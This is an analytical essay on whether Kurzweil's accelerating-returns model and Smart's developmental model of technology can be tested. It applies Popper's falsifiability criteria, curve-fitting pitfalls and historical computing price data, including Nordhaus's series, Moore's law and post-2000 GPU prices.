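# Do accelerating-returns and developmental models of technology make testable predictions?

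## What the two kinds of model claim

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast that forecasters can no longer rely on earlier trends. In mathematics, the same word means a date at which a fitted curve goes to infinity, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Some forecasters expect a singularity because of what a self-improving AI might do. Others argue from history as a whole that technology has followed a general pattern for a very long time, and that we can learn something from this pattern about where technology goes next.

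In the accelerating-returns model of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, technological progress speeds up because people use the products of each advance to make the next one. John Smart, an American systems theorist, has a developmental model. He compares technology to a growing embryo, in which a few large outcomes are predictable but most details are not.

Kurzweil and Smart both built on older ideas. In 1938 the designer Buckminster Fuller coined the word "ephemeralization" for the tendency to get more performance out of less weight, time and energy. In 1977 the astronomer Carl Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, with all of recorded human history in the last seconds of 31 December. This made it easy to picture how closely recent events crowd together. The roboticist Hans Moravec traced the growth of computing power back past the integrated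 circuit to earlier kinds of machine. Kurzweil extended that curve to technology in general, and Smart cites Fuller, Sagan and Kurzweil as forerunners.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and expanded it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which describes two feedback loops. In the first, the better methods produced by one stage of an evolutionary process are used to create the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design the next generation. In the second, a process that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and effort. Kurzweil applies both loops to biological evolution and to technology, which he regards as a continuation of it.

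Kurzweil says the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century should bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A constant ten-year doubling would give about 14,800 years; the larger figure depends on his further claim that the acceleration is itself accelerating. He does not define a unit for measuring a "year of progress". His mathematics concerns a narrower, measurable quantity, the price-performance of computing, which is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys.

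One objection is that exponential growth eventually runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they run short of food. Kurzweil accepts this for any single method, which he calls a paradigm. He expects the shrinking of transistors on a chip, for example, to follow an S-curve and level off. He claims that another paradigm then takes over, and that the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth. He counts five paradigms in computing (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits), with four successful transitions between them. The feedback loops explain why engineers would have better tools for finding a sixth, but they do not guarantee that one exists or that it will arrive in time to keep growth exponential. This part of the law therefore generalises from a few cases. Kurzweil does expect matter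 and energy to set a final limit, though not within this century.

### Four growth curves from one equation

Let V be the performance of a technology, for example calculations per second per thousand dollars. The basic feedback equation is dV/dt = gV, where g is the growth rate. It means that the technology improves in proportion to its current performance. Four assumptions about g give four curves.

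If g is a constant c, then dV/dt = cV and V = V0·exp(ct), where V0 is the starting value. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/c. Kurzweil derives it from two assumptions in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The first is that performance is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and the second is that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to performance. Together they imply that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level.

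Kurzweil then adds investment, which he assumes grows exponentially with time. The equation becomes dV/dt = c·exp(kt)·V, where k is the growth rate of investment. Dividing by V and integrating from time zero gives the double exponential V = V0·exp[(c/k)(exp(kt) − 1)]. Its doubling time shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero, so V is finite at every date. Kurzweil's 2001 formula for this case simplifies to the exponential of a multiple of t², which grows more slowly; the 2005 version has the right form. He prefers the double exponential because, on his data, the doubling time for computing fell from three years to one over the twentieth century.

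Suppose instead that the growth rate depends on how far the technology has come, so that g = c·V^e with e above 0. Then dV/dt = c·V^(1+e), and growth is hyperbolic. The quantity V^(−e) falls at the constant rate e·c, so it reaches zero, and V becomes infinite, at t0 + 1/(e·c·V0^e), where t0 is the starting time and V0 is the starting value. With a smaller e, V still becomes infinite, but later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, works through the same family with the exponent 1+e written as (n+1)/n and a starting value of 1, and finds that V becomes infinite at t = n. If the exponent is 2, this happens at t = 1, and if it is 1, growth is an ordinary exponential.

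The fourth curve has a ceiling, K. If g = c(1 − V/K), growth is almost exponential while V is small, slows as V approaches K, and stops there. This is the logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of an S-curve.

In the table, all four start at 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year (slightly less for the logistic curve). The other values, k = 0.02, e = 0.2 and K = 100, are arbitrary.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
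|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 61.0 | 97.7 |
| 40 | 35.5 | 54.6 | 458 | 3,125 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 148 | 5,385 | infinite |
| 60 | 80.3 | 403 | about 109,000 | no value |

After twenty years the logistic curve is only 6 per cent below the exponential, and the hyperbolic curve is only 10 per cent above the double-exponential. With noisy data, a forecaster could easily fit the wrong curve from either pair. By year 40 the hyperbolic curve is nearly seven times as high as the double-exponential, and by year 50 the comparison is meaningless.

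In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave two reasons for choosing double exponential growth over hyperbolic growth: infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and the trends to date fit a double exponential. Both are reasonable, but neither comes from the feedback loops, and small changes to his assumptions would make the growth hyperbolic, so that it reached infinity in a finite time.

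One such change concerns investment. Kurzweil says that resources flow to a technology because it has become more effective, but in his equation they grow with the date, regardless of effectiveness. If investment rose with any positive power of V, growth would be hyperbolic. Another change concerns knowledge. Kurzweil assumes that performance rises in proportion to knowledge, and calls this conservative because independent innovations really multiply one another's effects. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, makes the multiplicative assumption and sets V = exp(W), where W is knowledge. If people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, like an ordinary Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip). If computers do all the work, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V², which is hyperbolic. The general idea that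 progress feeds on itself is therefore compatible with growth to infinity, with very fast finite growth and, if there is a ceiling, with a plateau, and only data can show which is correct.

The choice of curve also affects what a singularity could be. A hyperbolic fit gives a date at which the curve becomes infinite. Kurzweil says that growth rates under a double exponential stay finite, with no mathematical rupture. He uses "Singularity" to mean the period when change becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. To date it, he needs a threshold from outside the curve, such as an estimate of the computing capacity of human brains.

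### Smart's developmental model

Smart has worked on his model since about 2000 and sets it out at length in "Evo Devo Universe?", his chapter in Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (NASA, 2009). The name comes from evolutionary developmental biology, or evo-devo, which studies how evolution and the growth of organisms affect each other. Smart leaves out the hyphen to distinguish his proposal, which he describes as speculative philosophy and systems theory, from the established science.

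Smart uses "evolution" more narrowly than biologists do. He applies it only to the production of variety, through processes that are random within limits, divergent and unpredictable. He uses "development" for processes that are directional and convergent, and whose outcomes an observer can predict statistically with enough past cases or a good enough theory. He attributes natural selection to the interaction of the two.

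He illustrates this with identical twins, who share their genes but differ in their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains. According to MedlinePlus, a US government health site, genes influence the size, shape and spacing of fingerprint ridges, but conditions in the womb affect the finer details. On the large scale, the twins look alike, mature at similar rates, and pass through the same stages in the same order, from growth to maturity to old age. Someone who had watched other children grow up could predict which stage comes next for either twin, but not the pattern on a single fingertip.

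Smart thinks the same division runs through every complex system, including technology. On this view, the particular inventor, place and design resemble the fingerprint. The order of growth corresponds to five successive platforms for processing information: the physics of the early universe, the chemistry of stars and planets, life, society, and technology. Smart proposes that this series may be statistically inevitable in any universe like ours, and that machine intelligence independent of biology is the stage now approaching. His rough guess is that 5 per cent of what shapes a complex system is predictable and 95 per cent is unpredictable. He also predicts STEM compression, in which leading computing systems use ever less space, time, energy and matter per computation and become ever denser in all four. Like Kurzweil, he expects acceleration to meet limits, because each platform eventually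 runs out of room for novelty.

Embryos pass through reliable stages because they inherit instructions that selection has refined over many generations. Smart recognizes that a universe would need something equivalent for the comparison to hold, and turns to the physicist Lee Smolin's hypothesis that universes reproduce through black holes and pass on slightly altered physical constants. If Smolin is right, the stages could be inherited. A weaker version of the claim, which doesn't depend on his hypothesis, is that physics leaves few good solutions to some problems. Smart's example is the streamlined fin, which any fast-swimming animal on an Earth-like planet needs. This version is easier to believe, but it supports claims about particular solutions much better than it supports a fixed sequence of five stages.

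Smart also has only one planet's history of technology to predict from, whereas a biologist can predict the next stage of an embryo after seeing thousands of others.

### Speed, direction and stage order

Kurzweil's main claim is about how quickly a measurable quantity such as price-performance grows and how that growth rate changes. Smart's main claims are about the direction in which quantities such as the energy used per computation will move, and the order in which different kinds of system will appear. Smart's argument does not depend on a particular doubling time.

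The two models overlap. Smart lists acceleration among the developmental trends of the universe, and Kurzweil also describes a sequence, from biology to technology to a hybrid of biological and nonbiological thinking. But either model could be wrong while the other was right. If computing settled into a constant doubling time, Kurzweil's second level of growth would be wrong, but Smart's stages would not be affected. If price-performance kept accelerating while the best machines used more and more energy per computation, Kurzweil could be right about the speed of change even though Smart was wrong about its direction.

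A technology can also move in the predicted direction without going through the predicted stages in order. Chips, for example, could become denser through any of several successions of devices. A claim about stage order is informative only if the stages could have come in a different order. Predicting that the transistor would come before the integrated circuit tells us little, because an integrated circuit contains transistors.

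### The separate idea of an intelligence explosion

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design their own successors without human help. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, described a singularity caused mainly by greater-than-human intelligence. The argument concerns only AI, and it depends on two premises: that an AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find for the process to speed up.

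Neither premise requires a law of history. An intelligence explosion could follow centuries of slow progress, and technology could accelerate for centuries without one. Kurzweil combines the two ideas because he expects machines that improve their own intelligence to continue the general acceleration.

The equations in Moravec's 1999 note also show why Kurzweil's and Good's claims need different evidence. In these equations, growth is exponential while people do the research and hyperbolic once computers do all of it, so researchers could not infer the growth law of the second period even from a perfect record of the first. They can use a century of computer prices to test Kurzweil's claim about the past, but to test Good's they would have to measure how much faster AI research goes as the AI systems doing it improve.

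## What would count as confirmation or refutation

A century of computer prices can test Kurzweil's claim only if some possible prices would have counted against it. *Science*, a lecture by the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) on how science differs from pseudo-science, illustrates this requirement with an example from 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a calculable amount. Arthur Eddington's expedition looked for the effect during an eclipse, and its absence would have refuted the theory. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which no case could test because every case fitted it. An Adlerian could attribute feelings of inferiority to a man who drowned a child, and equally to a man who died trying to save one.

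Someone who believes that technological progress is accelerating can always find another supporting example, such as an invention that spread faster than an earlier one. Popper's remedy was for theorists to agree beforehand which observations would refute their theories.

### Why a trend is not a law

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper distinguished scientific laws from trends in his discussion of theories that claim to predict the course of history. A law covers every case of a certain kind, while a trend describes what has happened in one place over one period and lasts only while the conditions behind it last. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he considers Marx's claim that societies accumulate means of production, such as factories and machines, which he would not expect to continue in a population that was shrinking fast. He thought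 that believers in a trend often go wrong because they cannot imagine what would stop it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he gave technical progress as an example of a trend that encourages people to confuse trends with laws.

Scientists also have to test a proposed law on new instances, but the evolution of life on Earth, or of human society, is a single instance. Popper added that someone who watched one caterpillar develop, however carefully, could not predict that it would become a butterfly. Smart's comparison with embryos has the same problem.

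Popper's third argument is that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow.

Popper accepted some kinds of forecasting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that most scientific predictions are conditional: if X happens, Y will follow. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest quotes Popper as saying that his argument still allows economic theories to be tested by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

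### Repeated trials and separate mechanisms

The sociologist Eric Dunning's *In Defense of Developmental Sociology* denies that social evolution is a unique process. Dunning argues that researchers can test a hypothesis about a pattern even if the pattern does not recur everywhere, and that sociologists study structures, such as tribal or feudal societies, which recur even though events do not. He also points out that if the process were unique, that would show only that we cannot find out whether a law governs it. Popper went further and said there was no such law.

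Dunning's reply works better for technology than for whole societies. Solar panels, batteries and DNA sequencers each have their own price record. Biologists can compare lineages that evolved separately, and archaeologists can compare societies that had no contact. Popper answered that apparent repetitions in history happen in such different circumstances that we have no good reason to expect them to stay parallel. Modern technologies also share one world economy and often the same computer chips, so fifty price curves may amount to far fewer than fifty independent trials. Checking Smart's sequence of five stages would require a second planet, however many price curves we had.

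Dunning also distinguishes the form of knowledge from its content, which bears on Popper's third argument. A forecaster may be able to extend a trend in the growth of knowledge without knowing what the discoveries will be, if there is reason to think the supporting conditions will last. Kurzweil's forecasts of calculations per dollar, for example, do not depend on a particular chip design. I think this answers Popper well when many different discoveries would keep the trend going, but poorly when the trend depends on a single invention that nobody has made.

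Researchers can also test a mechanism separately from the trend it is supposed to explain. In Kurzweil's equations, growing investment shortens the doubling time of computing, so if spending levelled off, the doubling time would become constant. This is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper accepted. An economist could look for periods of flat spending and check whether the doubling time stopped shrinking. If it kept shrinking, Kurzweil would have the wrong mechanism even though his trend had continued.

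In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess objects more broadly that Kurzweil tells a story in which the universe grows towards a goal, as an acorn grows into an oak. He argues that such stories are "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", because only someone standing outside history could see the whole of it. This seems right about purpose, since no series of prices could show that the universe has a goal. But Kurzweil also makes numerical claims, and Bess treats these as claims that could be false by arguing against them on their merits. He takes from Kurzweil a doubling in 14 years, another in the next seven, and so on, and calculates that after about 27 years a doubling would take roughly eight hours, which he considers absurd. Intervals that halve each time add up to 28 years, so Bess has described hyperbolic growth, and Kurzweil's double exponential does not behave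 this way.

Bess also recalls how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war in October 1962. The later growth of computing depended on their avoiding it, and a theorist who studied only price curves could easily overlook that condition.

### Five criteria for a test

We can score a forecast from either model if it has a quantity named in advance, a date or date range, a stated error, a null model (a simple rival explanation that the theory must outperform), and at least one observation that would contradict the theory. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. This is much more precise than most forecasts about technology, but it does not meet all five criteria.

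His figures for 2000 onwards are based on the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation. On his figures, this choice moves the forecast date by about six years. Anyone scoring the forecast should therefore decide which kind to count before looking at the prices.

The date also varies a little, because elsewhere in the essay he expects personal computers to reach the same capacity by around 2020. He says that changing his estimate of the brain's capacity by orders of magnitude would move the dates by only a few years, which is reasonable if computing grows as fast as he expects. But he gives no margin of error, so we can't tell whether 2026 would count as a success or 2033 as a failure.

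A constant doubling time is an obvious null model. If ordinary exponential growth predicts the price in 2023 just as well, a correct forecast supports exponential growth but not acceleration. Smart's claim that computing will use ever less energy per computation needs a different null model, because firms pay for energy and so have always had a reason to save it, whether or not the universe develops like an embryo.

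A doubling time that stayed constant for several decades would refute Kurzweil's theory, and a similar period in which the leading computers used more and more energy per computation would refute Smart's. Unless Smart lists in advance what belongs to the predictable 5 per cent, though, he can assign any surprise to the other 95.

One missed forecast does not usually refute a model of technology. Popper liked to cite the discovery of Neptune, which the astronomer Johann Galle found where Adams and Leverrier had used Newton's mechanics to calculate it should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Imre Lakatos asked what would have happened if Galle had found nothing. He thought astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt hiding the planet, before they blamed Newton's theory. Technology forecasters can likewise blame a missed date on a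 war or a recession, and they may be right. Popper objected to excuses whose only function is to save the theory. Neptune was itself proposed to reconcile Newton's theory with the odd orbit of Uranus, but that proposal was a good one because it predicted a position that Galle could check, and he might have found nothing there. A forecaster who explains away a failure should similarly offer a new prediction that could fail.

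### Hindcasts and misleading fits

A forecaster can test a theory without waiting twenty years by running a hindcast, which means fitting the theory's model only to data up to some past date, such as 1980, and comparing its forecasts for the following years with what happened. The forecaster repeats this with other cut-off dates and, if possible, other technologies, and does the same for a null model. One common null model is a random walk, in which each year's improvement is the past average plus a random shock. The theory passes if its forecast errors are reliably smaller than the null model's.

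Hindcasting is one kind of out-of-sample testing, in which researchers judge a model on data that they did not use to build it. Researchers can easily break this rule by accident. Kurzweil reports that he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and was surprised to find that growth was faster than exponential. He then presents equations in which investment grows, and these produce such a curve. Because he already knew that the 49 machines showed acceleration, they cannot serve as an independent test of it, though machines built later can.

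Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies, that extrapolation succeeds only if the forecaster picks a suitable curve, and that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

The wrong curve can fit the data very well, so a high R² is not enough to justify choosing a curve. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, and an R² of 1 is a perfect fit. Suppose that computing had followed Kurzweil's double-exponential formula exactly throughout the twentieth century. An ordinary exponential, fitted to the logarithms of those values, would still have an R² of about 0.98, but the two curves would differ by a factor of about 100,000 for 2023. A plot of the errors would reveal the problem, because the exponential would be too low at both ends of the century and too high in the middle.

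Cumulative data make R² even less informative. Suppose an industry produces 5 inventions one year and 15 the next, and keeps alternating for twenty years. A straight line through the yearly counts has an R² below 0.01, which is correct, since there is almost no trend, but a line through the running total has an R² above 0.99. The total can only go up, and each value includes all the earlier counts, so the twenty points are far from independent.

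Log-log plots, which use logarithmic scales on both axes, are useful for showing very large ranges, but they make large errors look small. If a fitted line rises steadily through nine orders of magnitude and every point is a factor of three above or below it, R² is still about 0.97. An error of that size could turn a forecast of 10 years into one of 30.

### How soon data can reveal a ceiling

A theory that forbids a plateau is testable only if we can recognise a plateau when it begins. When a technology on a logistic curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, it is at (1 − f) times the level it would have reached by continuing its early exponential growth. It is therefore 10 per cent below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50 per cent below at half the ceiling.

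Suppose a typical measurement is either twice or half the true value, which isn't unusual when people compare different machines running different tasks. The last column of the table gives the number of independent measurements needed for the gap to be twice the standard error of their average.

| Fraction of ceiling reached | Exponential divided by logistic | Doubling times since a tenth of the ceiling | Measurements needed |
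|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0 | about 170 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.6 | about 23 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 4.8 | 1 |

These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if the forecaster knows the original exponential exactly. In practice, people estimate it from the same noisy data, so the fitted curve partly follows the slowdown and makes it look smaller. Extra measurements also do not help if they all share the same bias.

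With a two-year doubling time, the technology takes a little over six years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half. During most of that time, smooth exponential growth is weak evidence against a ceiling. Two or three disappointing machines are likewise weak evidence for a ceiling. Anyone who announces in the first few years that growth has continued or ended probably doesn't have the data to know.

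### When a new paradigm rescues the trend

Kurzweil's clause about successive paradigms also makes the law hard to test, because it allows each paradigm to slow down before another takes over. Continued growth fits the law, but so does a slowdown, which can be explained as the old paradigm nearing the top of its S-curve before the next one has arrived. Without a limit on how long the next paradigm can take to arrive, no slowdown could contradict the law.

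Kurzweil was more specific about the next transition. He wrote that transistors would stop shrinking no later than 2019 and that the sixth paradigm would obviously be three-dimensional circuits. His projected curve also has no gap, so on a strict reading the successor must be ready as soon as transistors stop shrinking. But he mentions optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing as further candidates, and he does not say how long a delay would refute his prediction.

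The clause becomes testable if the forecaster adds a time limit and a rate. Suppose price-performance has been doubling every two years. The forecaster could define a stall as five years with a doubling time longer than four years, and predict that within ten years of the stall's start a different kind of device will bring the doubling time back to two years. If no device does this, the prediction has failed. Choosing the numbers beforehand matters more than their exact values, though a definition based on one bad year would be useless with noisy data.

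A successor technology can restore the old growth rate and still remain below the old curve. If growth stops for ten years and then resumes at one doubling every two years, the technology stays five doublings behind the original forecast, at 1/32 of the predicted level, and reaches every later milestone ten years late. A predicted date for the Singularity therefore holds only if the successor also makes up the lost doublings.

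The forecaster should also define a paradigm in advance. When chip makers could no longer raise processor speeds much by shrinking transistors, they put more processors on each chip. This could count as a continuation of the fifth paradigm or the beginning of the sixth, and the choice affects whether the clause has succeeded. For the same reason, the forecaster should keep the measure of progress fixed. Kurzweil says that his law applies to all of technology, but the speed record for crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976. A defender could point to safety or fuel use instead, but almost any technology is improving by some measure.

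The four past transitions in computing support the clause, but only weakly. If each transition had only an even chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen. Kurzweil also chose a technology famous for continuing to grow, and a fair count would include technologies that stalled without a successor.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil expects new paradigms to succeed old ones because the pressure to find a new one increases as the limits of the current one become apparent. Researchers could check whether spending on alternatives rises when progress in an established method slows. They would also have to check whether the spending produces a working replacement.

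## Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing

Kurzweil's law is easiest to test on the price of computing, because he published a formula for it and other researchers have collected their own price records. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil said that the computing speed a fixed sum buys, adjusted for inflation, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year when he wrote. He repeated these figures with little change in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). He extended the curve to get the 2023 forecast described in the previous section.

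### A doubling time that has to keep shrinking

If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the formula that Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century machines is

log10 S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Differentiating the formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. The doubling time falls by a factor of 3.4 every century, or by half about every 57 years. The formula agrees well with the three doubling times in the text. Its doubling time averages 2.8 years for 1910–1950 and 2.0 years for 1950–1966.

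Kurzweil's doubling time falls by a constant percentage, about 1.2 per cent a year, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would fall by a constant amount each year until it reached zero.

From 2000 to 2023, the value given by Kurzweil's formula rises from 2.5 × 10^9 to 1.1 × 10^16, a gain of about 4.3 million times. The null model for these years assumes that the doubling time stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, which gives a gain of about 550,000 times and a 2023 figure of 1.4 × 10^15. The two 2023 figures differ by a factor of eight, which is large enough to detect.

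### Two centuries of prices

The longest price record comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. His unit of speed is that of a person calculating by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He rated early machines mainly by how fast they added, and later ones by how fast they ran standard sets of programs. He then worked out what each machine cost to own and run, adjusted for inflation. His full list has 253 devices.

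Linking several measures end to end could introduce a large error over a trillionfold range. Nordhaus checked for this by having a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By those timings, the computer was 4.7 × 10^11 times as powerful as a person, very close to his index's figure of 4.1 × 10^11.

The table shows how fast the cost of computing fell in each period, according to his regression. His percentages are continuous rates, so a fall of 69 per cent a year means price-performance doubles every year. The last column gives the average doubling time in Kurzweil's formula.

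| Period | Fall in cost per year (Nordhaus) | Doubling time this implies | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | 3.1 years (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
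| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The biggest disagreement is about the years before 1945. Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Moravec (1998) charted 150 machines in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* and put the gain in speed over manual methods at a thousandfold by 1940. Nordhaus found that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps a tenfold improvement on a skilled clerk, and that the trend broke sharply around 1944.

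Data from this period are poor. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered only 12 reasonably reliable. But the estimates he compared for the same early machine differed by a factor of three at most, which is far too little to explain the difference between ten and a thousand. Two direct comparisons also favour his lower figure. In 1909 the Burroughs company, which sold adding machines and so had reason to exaggerate, reported that one of them made a clerk six times as fast. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added columns of 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan needed 120.

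If computing improved slowly until the war and quickly afterwards, a smooth double exponential fitted to the whole century would make a single jump in the rate of improvement look like a gradual acceleration.

The record after 1945 is mixed. Nordhaus found that costs fell by 37 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 per cent a year after 1980, so the doubling time shortened from 1.9 years to 1.1. The shorter doubling time supports Kurzweil, but the decade figures show progress slowing for about forty years and then speeding up abruptly, whereas his formula predicts that it speeds up slightly every year. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

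The second speed-up also did not come from a change of paradigm. Nordhaus points out that progress in the last three decades of his data took place within one technology, the stored-program computer running on microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel chip. The jump in the 1940s, when electronics replaced mechanical calculators, fits Kurzweil's account of successive paradigms much better.

### Six series and four curves

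The engineers Koh and Magee published another set of historical data in 2006. They measured how well machines store, transmit and process information, each with and without dividing by cost, which made six series. They kept only the machines that set a record when they appeared, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of each series, and concluded that all six had grown roughly exponentially.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, went back to the same data and disagreed. Fitting a straight line in this way assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors in different years are independent, but Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. They allowed for correlated errors and fitted a flexible family of curves that includes the hyperbolic equation from the first section, with the ordinary exponential as the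 special case e = 0. In all six series the best-fitting value of e was above zero by a statistically significant margin, so doubling times had been shrinking. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century.

This is good evidence that a single constant doubling time does not describe the long history of information technology. It is much weaker evidence for Kurzweil's double exponential. Nagy and colleagues compared the hyperbola with the double exponential and with a two-piece exponential, which changes its growth rate once. They scored the fits with a statistic that penalises a curve for each extra parameter. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. All the differences were too small to show which curve was best, and the dates at which the hyperbolas reached infinity were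 too uncertain to be meaningful.

The two-piece curve is the main rival to the double exponential, because it has only one speed-up in more than a century and predicts no further acceleration. Nagy and colleagues thought the two-piece curve would probably forecast badly, because a trend that has changed once may change again. They also allowed that the double exponential might predict best. Their data came from a 2006 paper, so prices from later years provide an independent test that their own analysis could not.

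### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law is narrower than Kurzweil's. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The familiar figure of 18 months comes from his Intel colleague David House and refers to the speed of computers, which rose because components became faster as well as more numerous.

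The extra speed came from shrinking transistors according to a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out in 1974. If engineers divide every length in a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor s, its capacitance also falls by a factor of s. The energy it uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage, so that energy falls by a factor of s^3. The smaller transistor can switch s times as often, so its power consumption falls by a factor of s^2. Its area falls by the same factor, so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With s at about 1.4, a new generation of chips has twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat. If a generation takes two years, total speed doubles roughly every 16 months.

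Kurzweil assumed slightly more than this. He wrote that circuits with twice as many transistors also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples every two years. That is the same as doubling every year, his figure for 2000.

Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leakage becomes severe at very low voltages, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage with each generation. If a transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4 and the voltage stays the same, a chip running 1.4 times as fast gives off twice as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds nearly level and using the additional transistors to put more processors on each chip. The extra processors speed up work that can be split into many parts, such as drawing graphics or training neural networks, but do little for work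 that must be done one step at a time.

One of the two improvements behind the one-year doubling had therefore more or less stopped, and the other alone gives a doubling time of about two years. Kurzweil had expected the limit by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, but heat imposed a limit more than ten years earlier.

### Prices since 2000

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the LessWrong forum, defends Kurzweil's curve against recent analyses that find a doubling time of two to three years. It argues that these analyses cover only the era of graphics processors (GPUs), which will follow an S-curve as every earlier paradigm did, and that Kurzweil's trend continues when viewed over a longer period. As evidence, it adds the AMD RX 7600 to his chart. This graphics card cost $270 in 2023 and has a peak speed of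 about 21.5 trillion 32-bit calculations per second.

This comes to 8 × 10^13 calculations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023, about 130 times as much. The formula passed the RX 7600's level in 2016, so the card arrived seven years late, although a gap of two orders of magnitude looks small on a chart that covers more than twenty.

The comments under *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* contain a more useful set of figures. A former chip designer used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing hardware to work out how long price-performance took to improve a hundredfold. The last column of the table shows what Kurzweil's formula implies for the same years.

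| Period | Years for a hundredfold gain | Average doubling time | Gain in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 6 | 0.9 years | 31-fold |
| 2003–2012 | 9 | 1.4 years | 290-fold |
| 2012–2023 | 11 | 1.7 years | 2,500-fold |

Around the time Kurzweil wrote his essay, computing was improving even faster than his curve, but since then the doubling time has grown longer, when under his curve it should have grown shorter. The list mixes different kinds of hardware, so the exact values are rough, but other records also show a slowdown. Blok (2011) tracked the prices of computer components in *Trends in Computing*, adding data until January 2021, by which time he saw a "dramatic slowdown". On the figures that Nordhaus cites, the speed of the fastest supercomputers doubled about every 1.1 years between 1993 and 2006. It has improved more slowly since about 2013, according to the same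 former chip designer.

The null model, a constant doubling time of 1.2 years from 2000, also does better than Kurzweil's double exponential. It overestimates the RX 7600 by a factor of 17, against about 130 for Kurzweil's curve. High profits on hardware don't seem to explain these errors. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had little room to cut prices in 2023, when its operating profit was only about $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion. The reported margins of 80 to 90 per cent that one commenter on the forum cites are for Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres.

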